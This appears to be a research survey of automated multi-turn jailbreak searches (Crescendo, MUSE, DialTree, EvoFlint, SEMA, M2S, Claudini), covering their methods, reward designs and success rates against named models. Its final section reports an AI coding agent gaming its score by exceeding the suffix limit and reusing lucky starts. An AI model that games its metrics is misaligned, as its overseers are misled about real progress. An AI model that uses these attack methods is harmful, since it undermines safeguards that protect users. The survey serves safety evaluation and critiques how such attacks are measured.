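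The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. With 4 options at each of 5 turns, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 conversations. Trying them all would take 1,364 queries (4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024), since conversations with the same opening can reuse the model's replies to it. A beam search instead keeps only the best few conversations after each turn. If it keeps 3, it needs 4 queries for the first turn and 3 × 4 = 12 for each of the other four, or 52 in all.

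A program can branch a conversation through an ordinary API because the program sends the whole history with every request. It can return to an earlier turn and continue differently, or delete a refusal so that the target answers as if it had never refused.

In making this saving, a beam search may drop promising conversations early. In the bookshop, a customer might start by asking what makes a good detective story. This could be the best way to begin, but the answer reveals nothing about the culprit and scores 0, so the search may drop the conversation.

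### Crescendo and ActorAttack

Two methods from 2024 follow strategies that people devised, and later searches use them as baselines and starting points. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). It begins with a harmless question related to the goal, and each later message builds on the target's last reply and asks for slightly more.

A small experiment on Llama 2 70B Chat, a 2023 model, suggests why this works. Russinovich and colleagues wanted a paragraph containing a swear word and led up to it with two milder requests. They estimated the chance of compliance from the probabilities of the reply's first word. The final request had a 99.9% chance of success after both milder requests, but only 17.3% when they left out the first. When the final request named the swear word instead of referring back to the model's own text, the chance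 fell below 1%.

The automated version uses GPT-4 to write the messages. If the target refuses one, the program deletes it from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, marked as refused. In 2024 tests with ten runs per request, it succeeded at least once on 49 of 50 harmful requests to GPT-4 and on all 50 to Gemini Pro. On average, 56.2% of runs succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro.

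ActorAttack approaches the goal through something associated with it, such as a person, a book or a social movement. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls each of these an actor, and later versions of the paper call the method ActorBreaker. An attacker model lists actors of six types, such as those who create, spread or regulate the harmful thing. It then plans a chain of topics from one actor to the goal and drafts the whole conversation, including predicted replies, before contacting the target. In the bookshop example, the chain might run from the novelist's life to the real crime behind the novel, and then to the ending.

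*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports that removing the chain of topics substantially lowered attack success on every target. Adding starting points helped, but by less each time, probably because each one is mainly another chance to find a chain that works.

### Keeping the most promising conversations

*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) applies beam search to conversations. A judge rates each reply from 0 for a refusal to 10 for a fully harmful answer. The program adds up the ratings in each conversation and keeps the conversations with the highest totals. It also collects partial disclosures and successful tactics from all the conversations for the attacker model to use in any of them.

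In March 2025, Tempest succeeded on 97% of 100 requests to GPT-4, using about 48 queries per success. With a single branch, it succeeded on 41%. Some of that gain must come from making more attempts, since a single branch of at most five turns uses far fewer queries. Repetition alone also raised the success rate of GOAT, a conversational attack that doesn't branch, from 46.6% with one attempt to 87.9% with ten attempts and 60 queries. Tempest's advantage over plain repetition is therefore much smaller than the difference between 41% and 97%.

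Adding up the ratings can also favour the wrong conversation. One rated 3, 3 and 3 ranks above one rated 0, 0 and 7, although the second has just come much closer to a fully harmful answer.

Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Reject, Remember, Retry* that even a single rating may be a poor measure of progress. Their method, R³, develops one conversation at a time. If an exchange doesn't beat the highest rating so far, the program deletes it from the target's history, but the attacker keeps a short note of what it tried and why it failed. In October 2026 tests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, five runs of up to 20 queries succeeded on 42.2% of HarmBench requests. The best other method succeeded on 15.6% with the same budget.

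Most of the gain came from keeping a record of rejected exchanges. Crescendo's program already kept a record of refused questions, so R³ mainly adds the reason for each failure and records weak replies as well as refusals. The rating worked only as a coarse threshold. Requiring a higher rating every time made attacks stall near the top of the scale. A search that ranks conversations by small differences in rating may therefore discard good ones.

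### MUSE: Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search estimates how good a move is by playing conversations through to the end. In *MUSE*'s version (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), each node is the dialogue so far, and each branch is one of three kinds of conversational move. Expansion brings in a related topic, decomposition asks about one part of the goal, and redirection gives the question a new setting or speaker. In the bookshop example, these might be a question about the author, a question about one suspect's alibi, and a request from an editor who is writing the blurb.

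Each round of the search has four steps.

1. **Selection.** The program starts from the empty conversation and follows the highest-scoring moves until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It tries a new move there and adds the resulting dialogue as a node.
3. **Simulation.** It continues the conversation with further moves until the attack succeeds or reaches the turn limit.
4. **Backpropagation.** It adds the result to the record of every move on the path.

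The score used for selection is

*Q* / *N* + *λ* √(ln *P* / *N*).

Here *N* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *Q* is the number of those tries that led to success, and *P* is the number of visits to the node. The first term is the move's success rate. The second is a bonus for moves with few tries, and *λ* sets its size. Suppose *λ* = 1 and the program has visited a node 10 times.

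| Move | Tries | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Decomposition | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| Redirection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The program chooses redirection, even though it failed the only time it was tried, because one failure is little evidence. If redirection fails again, its score drops to 1.09 and the program tries decomposition next. MUSE keeps weak branches but visits them less often.

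To test a node, the program sends the target the original harmful question after the dialogue so far. GPT-4o rates the safety of the answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is 1 if the rating is below 5 and 0 otherwise. Until some conversation succeeds, every success rate is 0 and the formula picks the move with the fewest tries. *LLaVAShield* (2025), which searches conversations that include images, uses a graded reward, so a reply rated 3 out of 5 gets 0.5. It also looks only a limited number of turns ahead.

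In September 2025, MUSE succeeded on 24% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o and 6% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 19.5% and 1% for ActorAttack. The gap was wider on Llama 3 70B, where MUSE succeeded on 44.5% and ActorAttack on 13%. All three models date from 2024. Success rates levelled off between three and five turns.

Removing any one of the three kinds of move lowered the success rate on Llama 3 8B from about 36% to about 30%, so all three contribute. But the results don't show that the tree search helps, because Yan and colleagues did not compare it with choosing the same moves at random. A success on GPT-4o took only 7.5 model calls on average, and one five-turn conversation needs at least five, so many successes probably came before the tree had collected enough results to guide the search.

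The tree's records also identify early turns that look harmless but often lead to a harmful answer later. Yan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to give safer replies at those turns as well as at the end, which cut MUSE's success rate against the model from 36% to 1.5%. Standard preference training cut the rate to 3.5%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the new method.

### DialTree: tree search as training

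*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) introduces DialTree, which uses a tree to train an attacker model rather than to find an attack for one particular goal. Each node contains the goal and, for every turn so far, the attacker's private reasoning, its message and the target's reply. The attacker writes four continuations of every node, for up to five turns.

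The program removes a continuation if its format is wrong or it has strayed from the goal. It then randomly keeps at most 32 nodes per turn, so a harmless opening is as likely to survive as a more provocative one, unlike in a beam search. A finished conversation gets a reward of 1 if a classifier gives any reply a harmfulness score above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Training uses GRPO, and since many conversations in a group share an opening, comparing their rewards helps show which continuation changed the outcome.

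Early training runs collapsed because penalising failed conversations also made the attacker less likely to write the markers that separate its reasoning from its message. Within 40 steps, almost every conversation was malformed. Guo and colleagues solved this by exempting the markers from the penalty.

The attacker was Llama 3.1 8B, trained first on 397 example conversations and then by reinforcement learning against Llama 3.2 1B alone. The 2025 tests did not use the tree search and allowed one conversation of up to five turns per goal. Across 12 models, the attacker succeeded on an average of 81.5% of 200 HarmBench requests, including 86% on GPT-4o, 71% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 53.5% on GPT-oss-20B. Before reinforcement learning, its success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.5%. GPT-4o judged which attacks succeeded, and it was not the judge used in training.

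A smaller version, with 200 training goals and two continuations per node, shows what the tree contributed. The rates below are averages over Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, three open models from 2023 and 2024.

| Attacker | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 53.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without a tree | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with a tree | 76.2% |
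| With a tree, but no format or topic checks | 51.2% |

Reinforcement learning alone gained 13 points, and the tree added about 10 more. Without the two checks, though, the attacker did no better than before reinforcement learning, so exploring more conversations helped only when the program removed the useless ones.

More branching also made the training conversations more varied, up to a point. An overlap score, where lower means more varied, fell from 0.55 with one continuation per node to 0.16 with four, then rose to 0.27 with eight. Seven-turn conversations worked slightly less well than five-turn ones. Guo and colleagues suspect that a single reward for a long conversation gives too little information about which messages mattered.

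They also read the attacker's conversations and found tactics that were missing from the 397 examples, such as gradual escalation and switching languages. These tactics were not new to the field, since Crescendo had already used gradual escalation.

### EvoFlint: evolving plans for conversations

MUSE starts a new tree for every goal. EvoFlint (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, September 2026) builds an archive of plans that it can reuse on many goals. A plan is a series of phases, each with an objective, a number of turns and sometimes advice on when to move on. A plan for the bookshop might spend two turns on detective fiction in general, three on the clues in this novel, and two on how the clues fit together. The plan leaves details such as the persona open.

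To test a plan, a language model fills in those details for a particular goal. The attacker model then talks to the target, following the current phase but writing its own messages. At the end of each phase, it gets a summary of what the target has revealed. GPT-4o rates every reply, and the program stops after ten turns, three refusals in a row or a clear success. Each plan gets three trials.

New plans come from four operators, all carried out by a language model.

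- **Targeted mutation** (35% of new plans) uses a plan's scores and the full transcript to work out where the conversation went wrong and revise the plan.
- **Unconstrained mutation** (35%) varies a plan without using its results.
- **Crossover** (20%) combines phases from two plans and adjusts the transitions.
- **Genesis** (10%) writes a plan from scratch for a risk category.

A plan's fitness consists of the share of trials that end in any policy violation and the peak severity, which is the highest rating of any reply in any trial, rescaled to between 0 and 1. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

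| Plan | Trials with a violation | Peak severity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 3 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 of 3 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A gets more severe content and B works more often. Both dominate C, which dominates D. A yes-or-no score would treat C and D alike, even though C got a partial answer that a mutation could build on. Peak severity depends on a single reply, so one mistaken rating can make a poor plan look good.

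The archive has one cell for each of six risk categories, and each cell holds up to 15 plans. Inside a cell, EvoFlint uses novelty search with local competition, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed in 2011 to evolve virtual creatures. This method gives each plan a novelty score and a local competition score. Novelty is the average distance between the embedding of the plan's description and those of its nearest neighbours. The local competition score is the plan's fitness rank among those same neighbours.

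A new plan enters the cell if no plan already there dominates it on these two scores. The tenth version of a good role play has low novelty and nine strong neighbours, so it will probably be rejected. An unusual plan with modest fitness can be accepted if the few plans near it are weaker. When the cell is full, the plan with the lowest combined rank is removed. This method needs no list of attack styles like Rainbow Teaming's, but it compares the plans' descriptions rather than how they work.

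EvoFlint also has a shared memory, so that each line of plans doesn't have to learn the same facts about the target separately. After each generation, a language model reads the conversations and writes one to three lessons, such as that the target refuses a certain kind of persona. The model that fills in the plans can use these lessons, and so can every operator except crossover and unconstrained mutation. A lesson gains or loses credit depending on whether the whole population does better in the next generation. This test is crude because a useless lesson also gains credit if the population improves for some other reason.

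### EvoFlint's results

Qiao and colleagues tested EvoFlint on 159 HarmBench requests. They compared it with earlier methods, including X-Teaming, in which several models work together to plan and revise each attack.

| Target model | EvoFlint | X-Teaming | ActorAttack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 62.3% | 57.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 76.1% | 19.5%* | 41.5%* |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 17.4% | 16.4% | 13.2% |
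| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 20.2% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 44.0% | 26.9% | 29.9% |

\* Tested on Qwen3.5-27B instead.

EvoFlint did best on every target. It beat X-Teaming by at least 28 points on GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but by only 18.2 points on Qwen3-32B and 15.6 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last two leads are smaller than the minimum of 28 points that Qiao and colleagues report for every target.

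The averages also combine risk categories with very different success rates. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, EvoFlint succeeded on 91% of the cybercrime requests, 9% of those about illegal activity and none of those about chemical and biological harm. On GPT-5.4, it succeeded on 88% of requests for cybercrime, 85% for misinformation, 47% for chemical and biological harm and 36% for illegal activity. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on at least 96% of the requests in every category. A developer can use these figures to decide which harms need more safety training, but the figures don't show which kinds of attack succeeded.

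Several of the comparisons are incomplete. X-Teaming finished only 94 of the 159 requests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 155 on GPT-5.4. Its 20.2% success rate on Sonnet amounts to 19 successes, compared with EvoFlint's 57 on the full set. To match EvoFlint, X-Teaming would have needed to succeed on 38 of the remaining 65 requests (58%), which is unlikely unless those requests were much easier. The Qwen results for ActorAttack and Crescendo are less useful, because the different target model could explain some or all of the gap.

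The methods also differed in search effort. EvoFlint ran for five generations, with 15 new plans per category and three trials per plan, which allows up to 1,350 conversations per target before the final test. The other methods used the settings in their published code, and Qiao and colleagues don't report how many queries each one made. The final archive for GPT-4o held between four and ten plans per category, so EvoFlint could also try several plans on a single request.

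Such choices can greatly change measured success rates, as they did for ActorAttack on GPT-4o. It succeeded on 84.5% of HarmBench requests in the tests by Ren and colleagues, 57.2% in EvoFlint's, 25.5% in DialTree's and 19.5% in MUSE's. All four used GPT-4o as the judge, but with different judging instructions, attacker models and numbers of attempts. A new method's lead over ActorAttack may therefore depend as much on how its developers ran ActorAttack as on the new method itself.

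EvoFlint uses the same GPT-4o judge to guide the search and to count its successes, so plans that exploit the judge's mistakes can raise the final score. The judge agrees with HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time, so some of its verdicts may be wrong, and Qiao and colleagues didn't check the results with a second judge.

It is also unclear which part of EvoFlint produced the gain. Qiao and colleagues credit the reuse and recombination of plans, but they didn't test the system without its archive, crossover or shared memory. They set out to measure whether the conversations were varied and whether the archive improved over generations, but report no figures for either. The starting plans already included versions of Crescendo and ActorAttack, and the paper doesn't report a success rate for those plans, so readers can't tell how much evolution added.

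## What single-turn and multi-turn searches each find

Compared with a single-turn search, a multi-turn search usually shows the target more context before the decisive request, lets the attacker adapt to the replies, and makes more attempts. Any of these differences could explain a higher success rate, and isolating each one requires a separate comparison.

| Difference | What to compare | What to keep the same |
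|---|---|---|
| Context | The same final request, with and without earlier turns | Final wording and number of attempts |
| Adaptation | An attacker that reads the replies and one that writes every message in advance | Attacker model, training and number of turns |
| Attempts | One five-turn conversation and five separate messages | Calls to the target |

Suppose a single message gets the bookshop's assistant to reveal the ending 20% of the time, and a five-turn conversation does so 50% of the time. Five independent single messages use the same number of queries as the conversation, and at least one of them would succeed 67% of the time.

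Crescendo's swear-word experiment isolated the effect of context by keeping the final request the same while changing the earlier turns. However, it tested only one request on a model from 2023.

### More turns

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested context on a much larger scale in *MultiBreak*, with 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns that pursue 2,665 harmful goals. Three small models wrote the scripts, and a program ran each script on four open models. The program kept scripts that succeeded in at least 75% of model-judge pairs, had another model rewrite borderline ones, and retrained the three small models on the successes.

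In May 2026, Song and colleagues compared these scripts with single messages for the same goals on five small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five harm categories where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

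That comparison favours the conversations. Song and colleagues had already selected the scripts for success, and the single messages came from ADV-LLM, which writes suffixes optimised against a Llama 3 model. Looking only at the categories with the lowest single-message scores also exaggerates the gain, because some of those scores were probably low by chance.

A smaller test avoids the selection problem. The trained writers produced conversations for 50 new goals, and Song and colleagues compared these conversations with the original single-message requests.

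| Target model | Original request | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains are 3 to 13 points, and part of them may come from the trained writers' wording rather than the extra turns.

The scripts' success rate across the five targets also varied by harm category, from about 60% in the lowest to 79% or more in categories such as phishing, cyber intrusion and risky medical or financial advice. These categories describe what the attacker wants, so they don't show which kinds of attack work better over multiple turns.

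The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge. On the DeepSeek model, Llama Guard rated 83.3% of the scripts successful, while GPT-4o mini rated only 26.6% successful. When people checked a sample of that model's replies, Llama Guard had flagged 60% of the harmless ones, and GPT-4o mini's verdicts matched theirs on only 13.4% of all the sampled replies.

### Plans that ignore the replies

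MultiBreak's scripts don't change in response to the target, so live adaptation can't explain their success. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that doesn't adapt either. It reads the goal and writes all its messages before the target replies.

The attacker, Llama 3.1 8B, first learned from its own outputs to write a numbered list of messages without refusing. It then trained by GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning described earlier, with a reward based on the target's last reply:

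*R* = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail).

A judge model rates each term from 0 to 1. Alignment measures whether the reply still serves the original goal. In the bookshop, a detailed lecture on the history of crime fiction might get 0.1 for alignment, 0 for risk and 0.9 for detail, for a reward of 0.045. A short reply that names the culprit might get 1, 0.9 and 0.4, for a reward of 0.65. (The full reward also includes a point for correct formatting.)

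The alignment term prevents the attacker from earning a high reward by changing the subject. Removing it lowered the average success rate from 67.5% to 50.4% in a smaller version of the experiment. When Feng and colleagues based the reward only on whether the target model refused, the attacker learned to ask harmless questions and never succeeded.

A February 2026 paper compared SEMA with other attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, with one attempt per request. Some of the other attacks had adapted their messages to a model's replies, but that model was not always the one tested.

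| Attack | Format | Replies it adapted to | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | Conversation | None | 79.8% | 76.7% | 70.6% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | Conversation | None | 62.3% | 3.1% | 32.7% |
| Crescendo | Conversation | GPT-4.1 mini | 47.8% | 45.9% | 34.0% |
| X-Teaming | Conversation | GPT-4o | 44.7% | 42.1% | 22.0% |
| FlipAttack | One message | None | 44.7% | 27.7% | 1.9% |
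| ADV-LLM | One message | None | 29.6% | 9.4% | 69.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | One message | None | 15.1% | 15.7% | 21.4% |

SEMA's results show that an attacker can succeed often without reading any replies. They don't show that adaptation is useless, because SEMA's attacker was trained with reinforcement learning and the Crescendo and X-Teaming attackers were not. When Feng and colleagues instead trained an attacker on successful fixed plans by ordinary fine-tuning, it succeeded on only 25.2% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini, well below both adaptive methods. Measuring the effect of adaptation alone would require comparing two attackers trained with the same reinforcement learning, only one of which could read the replies.

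Crescendo adapted its messages to GPT-4.1 mini's replies, yet they worked almost as well on GPT-4o. X-Teaming adapted its messages to GPT-4o's replies, and they worked slightly better on GPT-4.1 mini. The exact replies therefore seem to have mattered little, at least between these two OpenAI models. Both attacks did worse on Llama 3.1 8B, either because its replies didn't fit the messages or because it was harder to attack.

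Feng and colleagues argue that adapting to the target's replies can hurt an attack, since an attacker that follows harmless deflections may drift away from its goal. They cite ActorAttack, which was almost never refused by GPT-4.1 mini but succeeded on only 11.5% of requests. ActorAttack drafts its conversations in advance, though, so the drift may have started in those plans.

Extra attempts explain some of the advantage of conversations, but probably not all of it. In a repeated-attempts test on GPT-4.1 mini, Jailbreak-R1, which writes single messages, succeeded on 19.6% of requests with one attempt, 54.3% with five and 70.5% with ten. Its success rate with five attempts was higher than Crescendo's with one conversation. SEMA reached 79.8% with one conversation. The example conversations that Feng and colleagues print have five or seven turns, so ten messages from Jailbreak-R1 used more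 queries than a conversation of that length and still succeeded less often.

Feng and colleagues also trained a smaller attacker with limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns, and it did best with seven. The total length of its messages followed the same pattern, so the benefit may come from more text as well as more turns.

### Fitting a conversation into one message

An attack that doesn't need to adapt to the model's replies may not need separate turns. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) started with 537 conversations in which professional red-teamers had jailbroken a model. Its method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), drops the model's replies and puts the human's messages into one prompt as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside a short program. The prompt asks the target to answer the items in order.

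| Target model | Original conversation | Bullets | Numbers | Program | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B (2024) | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

In the last column, M2S gets three attempts and the conversation gets one. Individually, the formats beat the original conversation in 6 of 12 comparisons. Most of these attacks therefore don't need separate turns to get some harmful content.

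However, the compressed attacks produced fully harmful replies less often. Ha and colleagues counted any StrongREJECT score of at least 0.25 as a success, but the share of replies with the maximum score of 1 fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, it dropped from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. The scoring may also favour M2S, because the judge saw the answers to all the items in a compressed prompt but only the last reply in a conversation.

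Compressing a conversation into a single message keeps some of what the conversation provides. If the target answers the items in order, it writes its early answers before it reaches the last request, so it can still build on them. The red-teamers had also used a model's replies to write their original messages. M2S can therefore preserve what they learned from those replies, but a search over single messages might never have found the same attack.

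*X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for better formats. It starts with the three handmade formats and measures how often each succeeds. A language model then uses those results to propose new formats, and the program keeps the best for the next generation. Kim and colleagues raised the success threshold from 0.25 to 0.70 because so many prompts passed at the lower threshold that the search had little basis for choosing between formats.

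The evolutionary search ran for five generations on GPT-4.1 and produced two new formats. Overall, 103 of 230 attempts succeeded (44.8%). The new formats succeeded 47.5% and 37.5% of the time, compared with 52%, 34% and 52% for the three handmade formats, so the search produced alternatives but no clear improvement.

Kim and colleagues then tested all five formats on five models, with 500 attempts per model. The success rate was 64.8% on Qwen3-235B, 64.4% on GPT-4.1 and 47.0% on Claude Sonnet 4, but no attempt succeeded on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test didn't include the original conversations, which might also have failed on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro is surprising, since Shamsi and colleagues got high danger scores from it with a one-line system prompt.

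Song and colleagues built 880 new scripted conversations by attacking GPT-OSS-20B, and Llama Guard classified 32.4% of them as successful against GPT-5. The goals, conversations and judge all differed from those in the M2S test, so the results don't show that using separate turns caused the difference in success.

### One message or three against an agent

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained both single-turn and multi-turn attackers. Each attacker is a Qwen2.5 7B model without tools that has to persuade another AI agent to misuse the tools it has, for example by revealing a customer's private data. The agent runs on Qwen2.5 32B in an environment based on AgentDojo. An attack succeeds only if the environment confirms the forbidden action, so the success rate doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

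The single-turn attacker could write one message of up to 1,024 tokens, and the multi-turn attacker could write three of up to 64 tokens each. In February 2026, their success rates on the hardest tasks peaked at 73.1% and 77.4%, respectively. Both settled on short commands that imitate instructions to a computer system. The single-turn attacker used only about 70 tokens.

Nellessen and Kachman conclude that persuasion over several turns was unnecessary in this setting. But three messages of 64 tokens leave little room for gradual escalation, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer conversations. The 4.3-point gap between the peaks of the two training runs could also be due to chance. And, as Tava's experiments showed, an attacker rewarded only for success may settle on one kind of attack even when others work.

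The trained attacker's commands succeeded in 57.8% of attempts on DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in only 0.3% on GPT-5 Nano and 0% on Claude 3 Haiku. An untrained attacker instructed to manipulate the agent did slightly better on GPT-5 Nano (2.6%) and Claude 3 Haiku (1.2%). Longer conversations might work better on such models, but Nellessen and Kachman didn't train an attacker against them.

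### Which attack classes need a conversation

Few studies label their attacks by class, so sorting them requires inference as well as measurement. Ha and colleagues come closest to labelling by class, because they labelled the tactics in each human conversation and compared its score before and after compression. They counted a conversation as consistently strong if it scored at least 0.75 both times, and as a drop if its score fell from at least 0.75 to 0.

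| Attack class | Role of the conversation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing down a secret through successive questions | The attacker needs the replies | Inference: each question depends on the last answer |
| Gradual escalation that builds on the target's own text | The target's earlier text helps | Measured for one request to Llama 2 70B; inference for other cases |
| Asking the target to continue after a refusal | The target has to refuse first | Inference; in Ha and colleagues' data, 10 of 18 conversations stayed strong and 1 dropped |
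| Giving the target a persona | Often survives compression | Measured: 68 of 92 stayed strong and 4 dropped |
| Prescribing a format for the answer | Often survives compression | Measured: 140 of 226 stayed strong and none dropped |
| Chains of related topics, as in ActorAttack | Usually survive compression | Measured for a whole set of conversations, without labels for each attack |
| Commands that imitate system instructions | One message is enough | Measured on agents by Nellessen and Kachman |
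| Optimised suffixes and reversed or scrambled text | One message is enough | Measured in single messages; no comparison with conversations |

Ha and colleagues suggest that continuing after a refusal depends on having several turns, but only one of the 18 conversations listed for it dropped to zero. The label may also cover messages that only mention a refusal, which would work even if the model hadn't refused. Most conversations combine several tactics, so even the larger counts don't show which tactic caused a success.

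The evidence for chains of related topics comes from 600 conversations that Ren and colleagues released with ActorAttack. Ha and colleagues also compressed these into single prompts, which did at least as well as the conversations in 10 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that the chain matters more than the target's replies to each step.

Some tactics may even work better in one message. Compressing 39 conversations with irrelevant extra instructions into single messages raised the scores of 12 from near 0 to at least 0.75 and lowered the score of only one. Those 12 attacks were not new, since every conversation in the dataset had already succeeded against some model. But they had failed as conversations on the model being tested, so a developer who replayed them only in that form would have missed that they still worked.

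The results for suffixes and reversed text show why a developer needs both kinds of search. ADV-LLM's suffixes worked on 69.2% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, almost as many as SEMA's conversations, but on only 29.6% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini. FlipAttack, which reverses the text of a request, worked on 1.9% of requests to Llama and 44.7% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini. SEMA succeeded on at least 70% of requests to both models, but a developer couldn't tell from its success rate that Llama is weak against suffixes and GPT-4.1 mini against reversed text.

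## Searching over programs that produce attacks

GCG, MUSE and EvoFlint change the attack but not the program that runs the search. In a newer group of searches, a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run code) edits the program that generates attacks, runs it under a fixed budget, reads the results and edits it again.

Suppose role plays usually get the bookshop's assistant to reveal the culprit, while essay requests usually get it to reveal the motive. A search over prompts can improve either kind of request. A search over programs can also add a rule that chooses the kind of request based on the goal, or write a new stage that combines both kinds.

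Each step takes a lot of compute, because the program has to produce many attacks before the agent can tell whether an edit helped. But the finished program can produce attacks for goals that weren't used to develop it.

### Claudini

*Claudini*, a March 2026 study since updated, uses agents to search for improvements on white-box suffix attacks such as GCG. It adapts autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project from the same month, in which a coding agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. In *Claudini*, the agent writes an optimisation algorithm, which then finds the suffixes.

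The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It started with a library of 33 earlier methods, including their code and scores. In each round, it read the existing code and results, wrote a new method, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and used the outcome to plan the next one. Each new method was added to the library.

The score was the average token-forcing loss on five random ten-token targets, which have no meaning to exploit. The suffix had 15 tokens. The agent ran 100 experiments, starting on Qwen2.5 7B. When progress stalled, the researchers switched to Llama 2 7B, and when it stalled again, to Gemma 7B.

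For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a standard tuning program, to tune the settings of the 25 best earlier methods, with 100 trials for each. Claude had beaten the best tuned method by its sixth experiment. The table shows the losses on new random targets for GCG, for the tuned method with the lowest average loss (a version of I-GCG) and for Claude's 82nd method. Lower is better.

| Model | GCG | Tuned I-GCG | Claude's 82nd method |
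|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

Claude's method has the lowest average, mostly because it did so well on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, but it was not the best method for every model. On Llama 2 7B it did worse than plain GCG, even though the agent had run 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. On Gemma 2 2B, an earlier method called ADC scored 0.27 without any tuning.

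The researchers then tried the new methods on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In each of 50 ordinary tasks, they put a plain injection and a 20-token suffix into the untrusted part, and counted a success if the model output a fixed, harmless word. The best methods from Claude Opus 4.6 and from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, each succeeded on 100% of the tasks, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method. On the 8B version of the model, Claude's best method succeeded on 84% and Kimi's on 92%.

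The agents had developed these methods on other models and for another task, so the algorithms generalise. The test did not require the suffixes to generalise, because the algorithms optimised new ones using Meta-SecAlign's own weights. The test also fed tokens directly to the model, and some suffixes might turn into different tokens if an attacker had to type them as text. The model only had to output one harmless word, which is much easier to achieve than getting an agent to carry out a harmful series of actions.

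In separate runs, Claude's methods also clearly outperformed the earlier ones against the safety filter GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B.

### Where Claudini's gains came from

The agents depended heavily on the library. With all 33 methods, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best training loss of 0.12 on Qwen2.5 7B. When it started with GCG alone, its best loss was 2.12. GPT-5.5's best losses were 1.06 with the full library and 6.03 with GCG alone. Both agents had internet access in the GCG-only runs. Claude found one relevant published method online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept tuning GCG.

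Most of the progress came from combining earlier methods and tuning their settings. Claude's sixth method combined ADC with I-GCG's way of rescaling gradients. ADC optimises a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and gradually narrows each mixture to a single token. Claude's 26th method merged the sixth with another variant of ADC. Claude then made 46 versions of the 26th method that differed only in their settings, and the best was the 82nd method. Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same combination of ADC and gradient rescaling.

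*Claudini* finds new ideas mainly in the mechanisms that help a stuck search escape. In the random-target run, Claude wrote a method that randomly replaces some tokens after a period without improvement. Its best loss was 0.37, about three times that of the 82nd method, so it did not produce the best result.

### How agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the algorithm. In one run, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random starting points and started each attempt from the previous attempt's best suffix. The training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but the methods did no better on held-out requests.

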